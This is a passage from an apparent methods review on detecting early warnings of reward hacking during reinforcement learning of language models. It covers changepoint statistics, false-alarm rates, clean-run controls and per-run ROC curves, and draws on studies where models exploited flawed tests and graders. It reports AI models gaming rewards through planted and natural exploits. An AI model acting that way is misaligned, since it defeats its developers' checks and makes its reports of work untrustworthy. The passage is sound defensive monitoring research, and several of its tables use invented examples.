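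In other respects, natural hacking resembled the planted kind. When the Qwen Team trained a model without penalising shortcuts, its overall pass rate could stay high while its rate of clean passes fell sharply late in training. On three software benchmarks, the resulting model took a suspicious shortcut in an average of 38% of attempts. Planted exploits produce the same split between proxy and gold reward, which supports using them to study how hacking generally develops.

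No report published up to early December 2026 appears to use a stated rule to date the onset of an unplanted hack. Lyu and colleagues come closest, since their judges' flaws were natural, but they had to plant the tendency to exploit those flaws. The coding-agent reports show that developers can count some natural hacks during training. MiMo-V2-Flash's developers searched the rollouts for telltale commands such as "git log --all", though this method also counts failed attempts.

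A count like this includes only hacks that someone has already recognised. The Qwen Team regularly reviewed new rollouts for unfamiliar shortcuts and added them to its list. If a developer counts each shortcut only from the day it was added, the recorded onset is the day a reviewer noticed the hack, which could be long after it began. Saving every rollout and searching them all again with the final list would correct the onset for hacks that reviewers eventually found. The developer could then use the same records to check whether a precursor rose before a hack that nobody had planted.

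## Does the signal really move first?

Suppose a signal changes at step 50 of a training run and hacking begins at step 80, but nobody could have been confident of the change until step 90. A plot made after the run would show the signal moving 30 steps before hacking starts, which is evidence about how hacking develops. But usable lead time is measured from the alarm, which a developer watching the run live would have had only at step 90, so the usable lead time is −10 steps.

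### Detecting a change during the run

One unusual measurement may be noise, so an alarm often has to wait for several. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence as it arrives:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the latest measurement, in standard deviations above its normal level, and S starts at 0. The alarm fires when S exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k at each step keeps small fluctuations from adding up, and the floor at 0 keeps a long quiet period from masking a later rise. A common choice for k is half the smallest shift worth detecting.

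In the following invented series, a developer measures a signal every 10 steps, with k = 0.5 and h = 4.

| Step | z | S |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 40 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 70 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 80 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 90 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 6.4 |

At step 50, S is 0 + 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. At step 60 it is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3, and at step 90 it is 3.6 + 2.1 − 0.5 = 5.2, which sets off the alarm. No single value is more than 2.1 standard deviations above normal, but five high values in a row are unlikely to be due to chance.

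After a lasting shift of d standard deviations, S grows by about d − k per measurement, so the alarm takes roughly h/(d − k) measurements. For a shift of 1.5, that is four measurements, or 40 steps at this spacing. A developer who measured equally precisely at every step would wait only about four steps. Signals that take a lot of compute to measure, such as scores from two judge models, can therefore lose much of their lead to the wait between measurements.

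CUSUM also needs a normal level to compare with. A factory can use the long-run average of a stable process, but many quantities drift throughout training even without reward hacking. If response length grows steadily, CUSUM with a baseline from the first 20 steps will eventually raise an alarm whether or not the model is hacking. Runs of the same recipe without hacking give a better baseline, because they show what is normal at each step.

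### Dating a change after the run

Offline methods look at the whole series at once. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, describe one called PELT. It divides the series into segments so as to minimise

total cost = Σ (cost of each segment) + β × (number of changepoints)

How poorly a segment fits can be measured by the sum of squared distances from its mean. Every extra changepoint improves the fit, so the penalty β is needed to keep the method from fitting noise with dozens of changepoints.

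In the series above, treating all ten values as one segment gives a fitting error of 8.0. Splitting them after step 40 reduces it to 2.0, but the split also incurs a penalty. A standard penalty is the number of added parameters (here a new mean and a position) times the natural logarithm of the number of measurements, which gives 2 × ln 10, or 4.6. The split's total is then 6.6, which is below 8.0, so PELT would date the change to between steps 40 and 50.

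The calculation can place the changepoint that early only because it uses later measurements. If the developer had rerun it after every measurement with the same penalty, it would first have detected the change at step 90, when CUSUM also fired. A researcher who reports the changepoint as the moment of warning therefore overstates the signal's lead time by 40 steps.

PELT's main advance is speed. It discards a candidate changepoint once it is certain that a later one will always be at least as good, so it still finds the exact minimum. The speed matters for genetic data with very many measurements, but makes little difference for a training run with a few hundred.

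A bigger concern is that this cost function assumes a sudden jump in level, while many training curves change gradually. A single jump fitted to a gradual rise lands near the middle of the rise. Suppose that a signal and the hack rate both start to rise at step 60, but the signal levels off at step 100 and the hack rate at step 180. Their changepoints will fall near steps 80 and 120, so the signal will appear to lead by 40 steps only because it finishes rising sooner.

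*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that uses only the data seen so far. After each measurement, it updates a probability for every possible length of time since the last change. The user sets the hazard, which is the chance of a change at any given measurement. Suppose the hazard is 1 in 100, and each value after a change is five times as likely under the new level as under the old one. The odds that the change has happened start near 0.01 and grow fivefold with each value, reaching about 32 at the fifth measurement after the change, when the probability first passes 95%. A larger hazard would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms.

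An alarm built on this method should use the probability that a change happened within, say, the last ten measurements. The probability of a change at the current measurement won't work. With a constant hazard, it always equals the hazard, whatever the data, because only later values can reveal a new level. When the alarm fires, the method will also give an earlier measurement as the likely time of the change, but lead time should be counted from the alarm.

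### Two curves that both rise

Cross-correlation is another way to look for a lead. It pairs the signal at step t with the hack rate at step t + L and computes the correlation for each lag L. If the correlation is highest at a positive lag, the signal appears to lead.

Lagged correlation can be misleading when both series have a trend. If two series each rise by 1 per step for 100 steps, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 10, their expected correlation is about 0.89 at lag 0, 0.84 at a lag of 20 steps in either direction, and 0.68 at a lag of 50. A researcher who tried only positive lags could mistake these high correlations for evidence that one series leads the other.

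Differencing removes a steady trend by replacing each value with its change since the previous step. In this example, the expected correlation falls to zero at every lag. But differencing also amplifies noise. A hack rate near 5%, measured on 256 rollouts, has a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the change between two steps has an error of about 2 points. If the true rate rises by 0.2 points per step, the noise is ten times as large as the rise and could easily hide a real relationship. Using changes over 10 or 20 steps is a reasonable compromise.

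Series without a trend can also produce misleading correlations if each value resembles the last. For two independent series of 100 values, the sample correlation has a standard error of about 0.10 when the values within each series are also independent. If both series have an autocorrelation of 0.9, the standard error rises to about 0.31, so a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance. To correct for this, the researcher can prewhiten the series by fitting a model that predicts the signal from its own past, subtracting the prediction, and applying the same filter to the hack rate before correlating what is left. With an autocorrelation of 0.9, the filter replaces x(t) with x(t) − 0.9x(t−1).

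*Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (Li, Fan et al., 2026) shows how much these choices matter in 90 real training runs, which used supervised fine-tuning on language tasks, not reinforcement learning. The paper measures how differently individual training examples push on the model's weights and compares this with the gap between training and validation accuracy.

| Treatment of both series | Average correlation within a run | Runs with a positive correlation |
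|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 90 |
| Linear trend removed | 0.77 | 89 |
| Quadratic trend removed | 0.47 | 82 |
| Logarithmic trend removed | 0.44 | 79 |
| Changes over one epoch | 0.59 | 85 |

Removing a straight-line trend barely changed the correlation, because the curves bend. Removing a curved trend cut it by almost half, though it stayed positive in most runs. Smoothing the original series raised the average correlation to 0.90. Li and colleagues treat each run as one observation, however many checkpoints it has. The same rule suits reward hacking, because a run usually contains one rise in the signal and one in the hack rate, which gives only one observation of which came first. But Li and colleagues compared their two quantities at the same point in training, so their results don't show whether either one leads.

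A Granger test asks a more specific question, which is whether the signal's past helps to predict the hack rate once the hack rate's own past is known. The researcher fits two regressions. The first predicts the hack rate y from its recent values, and the second adds recent values of the signal x:

y(t) = a + b₁y(t−1) + b₂y(t−2) + c₁x(t−1) + c₂x(t−2) + error

If the signal adds nothing, c₁ and c₂ are zero. Suppose that 100 predictions have a total squared error of 1.00 without the signal and 0.90 with it. The test statistic is

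F = [(1.00 − 0.90) / 2] / [0.90 / 95] ≈ 5.3

The usual 5% threshold is about 3.1, so the signal passes. However, that threshold isn't reliable for series with trends, and a signal that rises steadily can pass just because it tracks training time. Differencing the series first, or adding the training step to both regressions, reduces the problem.

Even then, a signal can pass the test without changing before the hack rate does. The measured hack rate is noisy, so its past values give only an imperfect estimate of the model's current tendency to hack. A signal that measures the same tendency more precisely will improve the prediction, even if it changes at the same time as the hack rate.

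Beigi and colleagues ran something close to an informal Granger test when they sorted checkpoints by hack rate and joint PRIME score. Their lowest group covers every hack rate under 5%, so the high-score checkpoints in it might just have had hack rates near 5% already. On their averaged curves, the hack rate rose from 25% to 40% in 16 steps. If the log-odds grew at the same rate, a checkpoint at 4.5% would reach about 10% after 20 steps. The high-score checkpoints reached 37%, so the spread of hack rates within the group probably explains only part of the difference, although hacking may grow faster in single runs than in an average.

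### What reinforcement learning studies have measured

As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have applied CUSUM, prewhitening or a Granger test to a reward hacking signal. Most claims about leading metrics in reinforcement learning come from looking back at failed runs.

*What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose reward fell about 15 steps after its number of search-and-read steps per episode jumped. The guide recommends treating a count above roughly 1.5 times the usual number as a warning. A developer could apply this rule live, which makes it more useful than a changepoint, but it has the same limits for reward hacking as the guide's other warning signs.

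*LEGO-RL* (2026) examines one collapsed run of a 30-billion-parameter coding agent, in which the training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 over 29 logged steps. It proposes several monitoring rules, including one based on how closely the model's probabilities match between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them. This measure fell below 0.95 eight steps before someone stopped the run. Those eight steps are counted back from the intervention rather than from the start of the collapse, so they aren't a lead time.

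*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026) provides better evidence, with ten seeds for each combination of task, network and algorithm. It studies small agents in games and simulated robots, and measures how well each network's activity as a whole predicts its own future, beyond what the parts predict separately. This measure moved in line with reward over all of training but not from one moment to the next, as we would expect if the two only shared a trend. However, its early values also predicted a run's final reward better than several standard measures did, and a trend common to all runs can't explain differences between runs.

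*Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) compares the accuracy curves of a network and a slightly altered copy. It removes the trend in each 20-epoch window, then checks the correlation between the curves against 250 correlations that represent chance. Researchers could adapt this test to reward hacking by pairing one run's signal with another run's hack rate to get the chance correlations.

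### How a lead can arise by accident

The simplest cause of an apparent lead is a lower threshold for the signal than for hacking. Suppose the signal is an exact copy of the hack rate, whose log-odds grow by 0.05 per step. If the alarm threshold is 10% and onset is defined as 50%, the alarm fires 44 steps before onset. That may be a usable warning, but it isn't evidence that the signal moves before hacking does.

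PRIME's 40-step lead largely passes this test. The joint score starts near 0.15 and levels off near 0.77, so its threshold of 0.35 is 32% of the way up. The hack rate levels off near 0.65, so its threshold of 0.25 is 38% of the way up. Given how fast the hack rate was rising at that point, this difference accounts for four or five of the 40 steps.

Averaging over runs can also create a lead that doesn't exist in any individual run. For example, the signal and the hack rate might jump from 0 to 1 together in each of five runs, at steps 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140. The average signal passes 0.35 at step 80, when the second run jumps. The average hack rate passes 0.5 at step 100, when the third run jumps, so the averages show a lead of 20 steps.

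Beigi and colleagues report averaged curves, but averaging is unlikely to have produced their whole lead. If the score and the hack rate jumped together in every run, the average score would cross its threshold when 32% of the runs had jumped, and the average hack rate when 38% had. If onset times were normally distributed, a 40-step gap between those crossings would require a standard deviation of about 240 steps, which is more than the time from the start of training to onset. Averaging can still hide how much the lead varies, because an average of 40 steps could come from runs that all lead by 40, or from some that lead by 100 and others that lag.

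Smoothing creates an apparent lead when the window includes later steps. A centred 41-step window averages each step with the 20 before it and the 20 after. If a signal jumps from 0 to 1 at step 100, the smoothed curve passes 0.25 at step 90, ten steps before the jump. If the window used only past values, the curve would pass 0.25 after the jump. In the CHERRL environment, Wang and colleagues date onset with a centred five-step window. This can shift the measured onset at most two steps earlier, which makes a detector look slightly later relative to onset.

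Beigi and colleagues don't state a smoothing rule for their curves. A centred smoothing window would have to cover at least 81 steps to create a 40-step lead by itself, which would blur most of the run, but a narrower window could still have a smaller effect. The steps they report, such as 27, 47, 103 and 124, don't fit a regular spacing, so they either evaluated the model very often or read the crossings off lines drawn between evaluations. Like a centred window, such a line uses later data, because it can't be drawn until the second evaluation is done.

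A fourth source of false leads is fitting a probe after hacking has begun and then applying it to earlier checkpoints, which relies on information a developer wouldn't have had in time. PRIME's activation scores have this problem because their directions come from a checkpoint after onset. The 40-step lead comes from direct questions, so it isn't affected. To make the activation scores usable as an alarm, researchers could fit the directions in one run and test them in another.

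Even when researchers could have used a probe in time, its signal may come first without helping them predict when the behaviour will follow. In *Lagged Coupling* (2026), probes could read a target variable from a model's activations almost perfectly from training step 1,000 onwards, at every model size. The models' answers came to reflect the variable only gradually, and in larger models tens of thousands of steps later. A developer can't use a probe that is already near its maximum at step 1,000 to predict whether the behaviour will arrive at step 20,000 or 80,000.

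The size of the lead also depends on the threshold, although Beigi and colleagues found the same order of events at nearby thresholds. A developer could learn how much lead to expect only from new runs with the threshold fixed in advance.

The joint score and the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated questions both rise during training, so they could be correlated only because both change over time. The researchers also answer this objection with timing, since the score rose about 45 steps earlier. But even two unrelated rising curves would cross their thresholds in some order, so the earlier rise doesn't rule out a shared trend.

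### Two checks across seeds

A signal that tracks hacking should fire earlier in runs that hack earlier. We can test this with repeated runs of one recipe, because Deng and colleagues found that the onset of hacking varies by chance between them. The invented example below uses five such runs to compare two signals with a rule that always raises the alarm at step 110.

| Run | Onset | Alarm X | Lead X | Alarm Y | Lead Y | Lead of fixed alarm |
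|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 | 30 | 110 | −10 | −10 |
| B | 120 | 75 | 45 | 105 | 15 | 10 |
| C | 150 | 115 | 35 | 115 | 35 | 40 |
| D | 170 | 120 | 50 | 108 | 62 | 60 |
| E | 210 | 170 | 40 | 112 | 98 | 100 |
| Average | 150 | 110 | 40 | 110 | 40 | 40 |

All three signals have an average lead of 40 steps. Signal X fires 30 to 50 steps before onset in every run, while signal Y fires near step 110 whether or not the model later starts reward hacking.

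The *shuffled-run check* pairs each run's alarm with another run's onset and compares the spread of the leads. The average lead can't be used because it equals the average onset minus the average alarm, which is 40 steps however the runs are paired. For signal X, the 20 mismatched pairs have leads from −70 to 140 steps, and in five of them the alarm is late. There are 120 ways to assign five alarms to five onsets, and the true assignment gives the smallest standard deviation, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. For signal Y, 35 of the 120 assignments have a spread as small as the true one or smaller, so there is no sign that its alarms are related to the onsets in their own runs.

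The *fixed-step check* compares the signal with an alarm that goes off at a preset step, whatever the model is doing. Suppose a developer wants between 20 and 60 steps of warning, which is enough time to act but not so much that the run has barely started. Signal X provides this in all five runs, the fixed alarm in two and signal Y in one. Signal Y therefore takes effort to measure but does no better than the fixed alarm. The fixed step here matches the signals' average alarm step. In a real comparison, researchers should choose it from other runs, or from a forecast such as one from Deng and colleagues' simulator, so that the fixed alarm doesn't benefit from hindsight either.

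Both checks should use runs from a single recipe. A higher learning rate may speed up hacking and everything else in training, so a signal could match onsets across recipes just by reflecting the learning rate. The checks also need onsets that vary. If every repeat starts hacking within a few steps of the others, a fixed alarm will work almost as well as any signal.

Neither check is possible for PRIME from the published results, because Beigi and colleagues don't report the alarm and onset steps for each run. On their averaged curves, an alarm fixed at step 124 would have the same 40-step lead. They also report that onset is more than 60 steps away when the score is about 0.15, about 40 steps away at 0.35, and about 20 steps away at 0.55. A good precursor would produce this pattern, but so would any quantity that rises at about the same training steps in every run, if the runs all begin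 to hack near step 164.

### Leads, lags and ties

An average can even indicate the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues report each detector's signed error in each of their six CHERRL runs. These errors are not true lead times, but the same arithmetic applies. A positive error means the detector's date came before the reference onset.

| Run | Claude Code with Haiku | RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus |
|---|---|---|
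| VerInstruct, self-praise | −12 | −4 |
| VerInstruct, words | −34 | −16 |
| HealthBench, words | −9 | 5 |
| HealthBench, tone | −33 | −7 |
| VerInstruct, format | −30 | −82 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 302 | 6 |
| Average | 31 | −16 |
| Median | −21 | −5.5 |

With Haiku, the average date is 31 steps early, but only because of one run. The dates from the other five runs are all late.

Differences smaller than the timing error should count as ties. That error depends on the gap between evaluations and on how much the alarm step varies across repeated measurements. RHDA's alarm step had a standard deviation of about 8 steps in repeated trials, so 10 steps is a reasonable cutoff here. With that cutoff, RHDA has four ties, two lags and no leads, while Claude Code with Haiku has one tie, four lags and one lead. Missed onsets need a separate count. Readers who have the individual values can also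 apply a different cutoff or repeat the shuffled-run check.

The record for each run should also include what set off the alarm. Claude Code with Haiku was early in only one run, by 302 steps, and the behaviour it flagged there was the growing length of the answers, not the planted shortcut, which was self-praise.

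## Does the signal stay quiet when no hacking follows?

If every run in a study ends in hacking, nobody can show that an alarm was false, because hacking always follows eventually. In one CHERRL run, for example, Claude Code with Haiku raised its alarm at step 158, before the reference onset at step 460. Wang and colleagues could only score this as an early date. If the run had ended at step 400, the alarm would have been false.

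Researchers have to measure the false-alarm rate on clean runs, which are training runs without hacking, and the rate depends heavily on which clean runs they pick. In a run with hacking, the hacking usually starts only once, and everything before that leads up to it. Researchers who predict epileptic seizures from brain recordings, by contrast, can count false alarms in the hours between a patient's seizures.

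### Kinds of clean run

| Clean run | What a signal that stays quiet is not merely tracking |
|---|---|
| Random reward | Any change in the model's weights |
| Loophole closed | Time spent training, or ordinary progress |
| Gold reward | Improvement at the intended task |
| Loophole open but never found | The opportunity to hack |
| Sudden honest improvement | Any rapid change in behaviour |

Training with random rewards is the easiest test for a signal to pass. GRPO rescales each group's rewards to the same spread, so the updates are as large as usual, but they push the model in no consistent direction. The model learns little, so a signal that depends on learning should not move.

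Closing the loophole is a better test because the model still improves, and its answers may get longer as they would in any run. *Can long-term historical data from electronic medical records improve surveillance for epidemics* uses a similar control. Researchers added a simulated epidemic to real records and ran the same detector with and without it. They counted an alarm as true only if it appeared with the epidemic and not without it.

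Training runs can be paired in the same way by giving them the same seed, but this unfairly penalizes very early warnings. Until a hack first earns a reward, both runs receive identical rewards, so with deterministic software the two models are identical too. Any signal that fires before then will fire at the same step in both runs, and the researcher must count one of those alarms as false. This is a small problem for an exploit that the model already uses every few steps, since the runs soon diverge, but a serious one for the rare exploits that EleutherAI hoped to catch before they first appeared.

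Training on the gold reward can differ from closing the loophole. When Beigi and colleagues blocked all three pytest exploits, they kept the incomplete tests, so a program that would fail on untested cases could still earn full reward. A signal that tracks whether programs neglect untested cases might rise in that run but not in one trained on the gold reward.

Runs where the loophole stays open but no hacking follows are a harder test for any signal based on knowledge of exploits, since a model can know an exploit and never use it. In some of these runs, hacking may just not have started yet, because its onset varied a lot between repeats in Deng and colleagues' experiments. Wong and colleagues' easier coding mix provides more convincing cases, because four of its ten runs showed no hacking and doubling the length of training made little difference.

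Sudden honest improvement is probably the hardest test for general warning signs such as autocorrelation, entropy or divergence from the starting model. Clay and colleagues' Qwen2-7B, for example, suddenly learned the film quotation, which was its assigned task. A signal that only detects rapid change would give a false alarm here. No published test of a reward hacking precursor appears to include a run chosen for such an improvement.

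Clean runs should also include plenty of failed work. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a monitor with 8 billion parameters read the work of a smaller agent on a task where the agent almost never tried to cheat. The monitor flagged 77 of 162 honest failures (48%) and 39 of 113 honest successes (35%). In nearly all the failures, the agent had done correct work without marking it complete. Its visible score was therefore lower than it deserved, so the monitor can't have been reacting to inflated scores. Another version of the monitor flagged 30% of the failures and 26% of the successes.

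This difference could set off an alarm based on the number of flagged rollouts, even if the model never hacks. If training moved from easy problems to harder ones and the model's honest success rate fell from 80% to 20%, the share of flagged rollouts would rise from about 37% to 45%. With 256 rollouts per step, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points, so the rise would be noticeable.

### The controls in published studies

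EleutherAI compared its exploit-trained model with models fine-tuned on ordinary benchmark data and on "misaligned" benchmark data. The misaligned data mostly seemed to make the model refuse more questions. The exploit-trained model was trained on exploitable programming problems much like the test problems, while the control data differed in style, format and content. A signal could therefore separate these models by detecting familiarity with the problem format.

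The two exploit types that failed to take hold in the exploit-trained model are much better controls. The signal ranked both below all six types that did take hold, which a random ranking would do one time in 28. With all ten negatives included, the chance of a perfect ranking falls to one in 8,008, but mostly because of the easy comparisons. The 16 cases are also consistent with eight exploit types measured in two models, which would mean the perfect AUC comes from one hacking run and one clean run.

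CHERRL has better clean runs, but Wang and colleagues report detector results only for the six runs where hacking occurred. For the other two settings, a tone bonus on VerInstruct and a format bonus on HealthBench, an appendix shows only the training curves. Wang and colleagues also trained a model without any bonus on each dataset, which makes four possible clean runs. Their agent, RHDA, cost about five cents per run with Qwen3.5-plus, so testing it on all four would have cost about 20 cents.

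The explanations that came with the alarms suggest that this test matters. Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus dated the hack in both self-praise runs to within 14 steps of the reference, but described it as an exploit of structured formatting. Claude Code with Haiku attributed the hack in a run that rewarded certain words to "length optimization". Answers can get longer or more structured in honest training too, and an agent asked to find reward hacking may report these changes as hacks. RHDA can finish without raising an alarm, but nobody has reported how often it does so on a clean run. The fixed monitors missed three of the six hacking runs, and without clean runs we can't tell whether they at least raise few false alarms.

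An alarm in a run without a bonus might still be correct, because the clean judge is a language model and may have biases that the trained model could learn to exploit. Someone would have to read the flagged answers before counting the alarm as false.

Beigi and colleagues don't report a run in which their main model trained from the start without hacking. The closest case is Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which ended with a joint PRIME score far below the 0.35 threshold, so it presumably would not have triggered the alarm. But a model that small may be unable to explain any exploit clearly, which would make a low score easy to get. The other controls branched off from the main model at step 180, after its score had passed the threshold, so they test whether the score falls back below the threshold, not whether it would have crossed it in a run without hacking.

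### An alarm about a model that has stopped hacking

In the gold-reward branch, the hack rate fell to 3% while the joint score stayed near 0.73. If the alarm is meant to predict behaviour in the current run, this is a false alarm that lasts for the whole branch. But it was correct if it is meant to predict what the model would do when the flawed tests return, because sustained hacking came back in 22 steps.

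The two targets are useful for different decisions. A developer deciding whether to pause a run needs to know whether hacking will occur under the current reward. Re-exposure matters more if the developer plans to train the same model in another environment, where the grader may have similar flaws.

Researchers have to choose what the signal should predict before they see the results. Otherwise they can excuse any false alarm by saying the model had a hidden ability to hack. If they choose hacking after re-exposure to the loophole, a low hack rate no longer shows that a run is clean. They would have to reopen the loophole at the end of every control run, including those with low scores, and measure how long hacking takes to appear.

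The PRIME experiment did this only for a high-scoring model that had hacked before. Training another copy on the gold reward from step 0 and then giving it the flawed tests would be informative. If its score was low and hacking took about 164 steps to appear, that would support the score as a warning signal. If its score was high and hacking still took that long, the alarm would be false under either target.

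### An ROC curve with one point per run

An evaluation should measure false alarms per run rather than per checkpoint, because that is how a developer experiences them. Suppose five runs without reward hacking have 200 checkpoints each, and ten of the 1,000 checkpoints exceed the alarm threshold. The false-alarm rate per checkpoint is 1%, but the rate per run is 20% if all ten are in the same run and 100% if there are two in each run.

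Scoring by checkpoint can also make detection look better than it is. A run that starts hacking at step 100 and continues to step 200 contributes 100 checkpoints where the model already hacks. A signal that only reflects current hacking will do well on them without giving any warning. In disease surveillance, *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance* makes a similar distinction by reporting sensitivity both per outbreak day and per outbreak.

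To build the curve by run, we can represent each run by its highest score, using only scores before onset for hacking runs. A run triggers an alarm if its highest score reaches the threshold. In this invented example, the last column counts only alarms raised at least 20 steps before onset.

| Run | Outcome | Highest score that counts | Highest score at least 20 steps before onset |
|---|---|---|---|
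| A | hacks | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| B | hacks | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| C | hacks | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| D | hacks | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| E | hacks | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| F | clean | 0.69 | – |
| G | clean | 0.52 | – |
| H | clean | 0.41 | – |
| I | clean | 0.33 | – |
| J | clean | 0.28 | – |

At a threshold of 0.60, the alarm fires before onset in runs A, B, C and D, and it also fires in clean run F. The detection rate is therefore 80% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. These two rates give one point on the ROC curve, and repeating the calculation at other thresholds gives the other points.

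| Threshold | Clean runs with an alarm | Hacking runs caught before onset | Hacking runs caught at least 20 steps before onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.60 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.45 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.40 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.29 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Requiring the lead does not change the false alarms, but it lowers the whole curve. The hacking run has the higher score in 22 of the 25 possible pairs without the requirement (AUC 0.88), but in only 15 with it (AUC 0.60).

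An AUC of 0.60 is further above chance than it looks, because chance is below 0.5 here. If onset is at step 100 and the alarm must come 20 steps earlier, a hacking run has only 80 steps in which to reach a high score, while a clean run has 200. If the signal is pure independent noise, each of the 280 values is equally likely to be the highest, so the hacking run has the higher maximum with probability 80/280, or 0.29. Cutting the clean runs off at step 80 as well would bring chance back to 0.5, and is the right comparison for testing whether the signal contains information. For the false-alarm rate, the clean runs should keep their full length, because a developer would leave the alarm on throughout training.

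### Two hundred chances to be wrong

An alarm that rarely fires at any one check can still fire in most clean runs. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 checks is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

With 20 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run is 18%. To keep that chance at 5% over 200 checks, the developer needs a false-alarm chance of about one in 3,900 at each check. If the noise is normally distributed, that means raising the threshold from 2.3 to about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean.

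CUSUM, which adds up evidence over successive checks, has the same problem. The software company SAS publishes tables of the average number of checks before CUSUM raises an alarm. The figures below are for the one-sided version, which detects only increases, with k = 0.5. The percentages are calculated from these averages, assuming false alarms arrive at a constant rate.

| Threshold h | Average checks before a false alarm | Clean runs of 200 checks with a false alarm | The same, if the baseline is 0.25 standard deviations too low | Average checks to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
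|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 45% | 93% | 8.4 |
| 5 | 931 | 19% | 76% | 10.4 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 8% | 55% | 12.4 |

A two-sided CUSUM, which also detects falls, raises a false alarm about every 465 checks at h = 5, or in roughly 35% of clean runs. In the one-sided version, raising h from 4 to 6 is worthwhile because it removes most of the false alarms and delays detection by only four more checks. A slightly wrong baseline undoes much of this improvement, which is a serious problem for quantities that drift during clean runs.

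These figures assume that each check's noise is independent of the last, but training signals are usually autocorrelated. For a simple threshold, autocorrelation reduces the number of false alarms per run because high values cluster. The 87% falls to roughly 80% if the lag-one autocorrelation is 0.6, and to about half if it is 0.9.

The effect on CUSUM is the opposite and much larger. When the noise has a lag-one autocorrelation of φ, the variance of its sum over many checks is about (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times what it would be with independent noise. At φ = 0.6 this factor is 4, so the standard deviation doubles. CUSUM then behaves roughly as if k and h were half as large, at 0.25 and 2.5. For those values, SAS lists an average of 27 checks before a false alarm, compared with 931 at k = 0.5 and h = 5, so nearly every clean run of 200 checks would have a false alarm.

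The developer could restore the original false-alarm rate by doubling both k and h. But detecting a shift of one standard deviation would then take about 38 checks on average instead of 10. With one check per step, that would use up nearly all of a 40-step lead.

The halving rule is only an approximation. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) derives equations for the average time to a false alarm with autocorrelated data, finds that they have no analytic solution, and estimates the time by simulation. With enough clean runs, a developer could avoid the calculation by recording the highest CUSUM value in each run and choosing a threshold that few runs reach. This accounts for both the repeated checks and the autocorrelation.

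It also matters whether the false-alarm rate is measured per check or per training run. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* set thresholds so that the methods it compared had equal false-alarm rates, including a rate of 0.005 per daily check. At that rate, a health department would get a false alarm about every six months. A training run with 200 independent checks would have a 63% chance of at least one.

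### Plotting lead against false alarms

An ROC curve with a required lead treats 21 steps of warning and 100 steps as equally good. Fawcett and Provost (1999), in *Activity Monitoring*, studied problems such as phone fraud, where an alarm loses value with every day of delay. They proposed the activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC), which plots how quickly a detector responds against how often it raises false alarms. Provost (2001), in a talk of the same name, also recommended counting false alarms per unit of time. For training, this could be per 1,000 steps, which would allow a fair comparison between short and long runs.

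The usual AMOC rules need one change for a precursor. *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled* counts every alarm before the start of an outbreak as false. A precursor is supposed to raise an alarm before hacking starts, so this rule would count its correct alarms as false. For reward hacking, the horizontal axis should be the share of clean runs with an alarm, and the vertical axis should be the lead time in hacking runs.

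Suppose that the ten invented runs had these median leads, with a missed run counted as zero:

| Threshold | Clean runs with an alarm | Leads in runs A to E | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0% | 22, 6, 12, missed, missed | 6 |
| 0.60 | 20% | 35, 9, 25, 3, missed | 9 |
| 0.45 | 40% | 48, 18, 38, 11, 2 | 18 |
| 0.40 | 60% | 52, 24, 44, 16, 7 | 24 |
| 0.29 | 80% | 70, 41, 60, 30, 21 | 41 |

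A developer who wants a median warning of at least 20 steps must accept false alarms in three of the five clean runs. A paper could truthfully report either a lead of 41 steps or no false alarms, but no single threshold gives both.

The median lead has to include missed runs. The Ross River study measured timeliness only for the outbreaks that each method detected. If we did that here, the median lead at a threshold of 0.70 would be 12 steps instead of 6, and raising the threshold could make the lead look longer by dropping the runs with the shortest warnings.

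### Rules from seizure prediction

Seizure researchers face a similar problem, since a warning is useful only if it leaves time to act and the seizure follows reasonably soon. *An end-to-end seizure prediction approach using long short-term memory network* describes two intervals for judging an alarm. The *seizure prediction horizon* starts at the alarm and gives the patient time to act. The *seizure occurrence period* comes next. An alarm is false if the seizure begins before or after this period, or not at all. *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction* uses a 10-minute horizon and a 30-minute occurrence period.

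For a training run, the horizon might be 20 steps and the occurrence period 60. An alarm at step 124 would then be correct if hacking began between steps 144 and 204. PRIME's averaged curves would meet this condition, since hacking began near step 164. The CHERRL alarm at step 158 would be false, because hacking began at step 460, after the occurrence period would have ended at step 238.

Under these rules, a run that ends in hacking can contain a false alarm, but clean runs are still necessary. If most runs of a recipe start hacking between steps 130 and 190, an alarm that always fires at step 110 will be correct in nearly all of them. Only a clean run would show that the alarm fires whether or not hacking follows.

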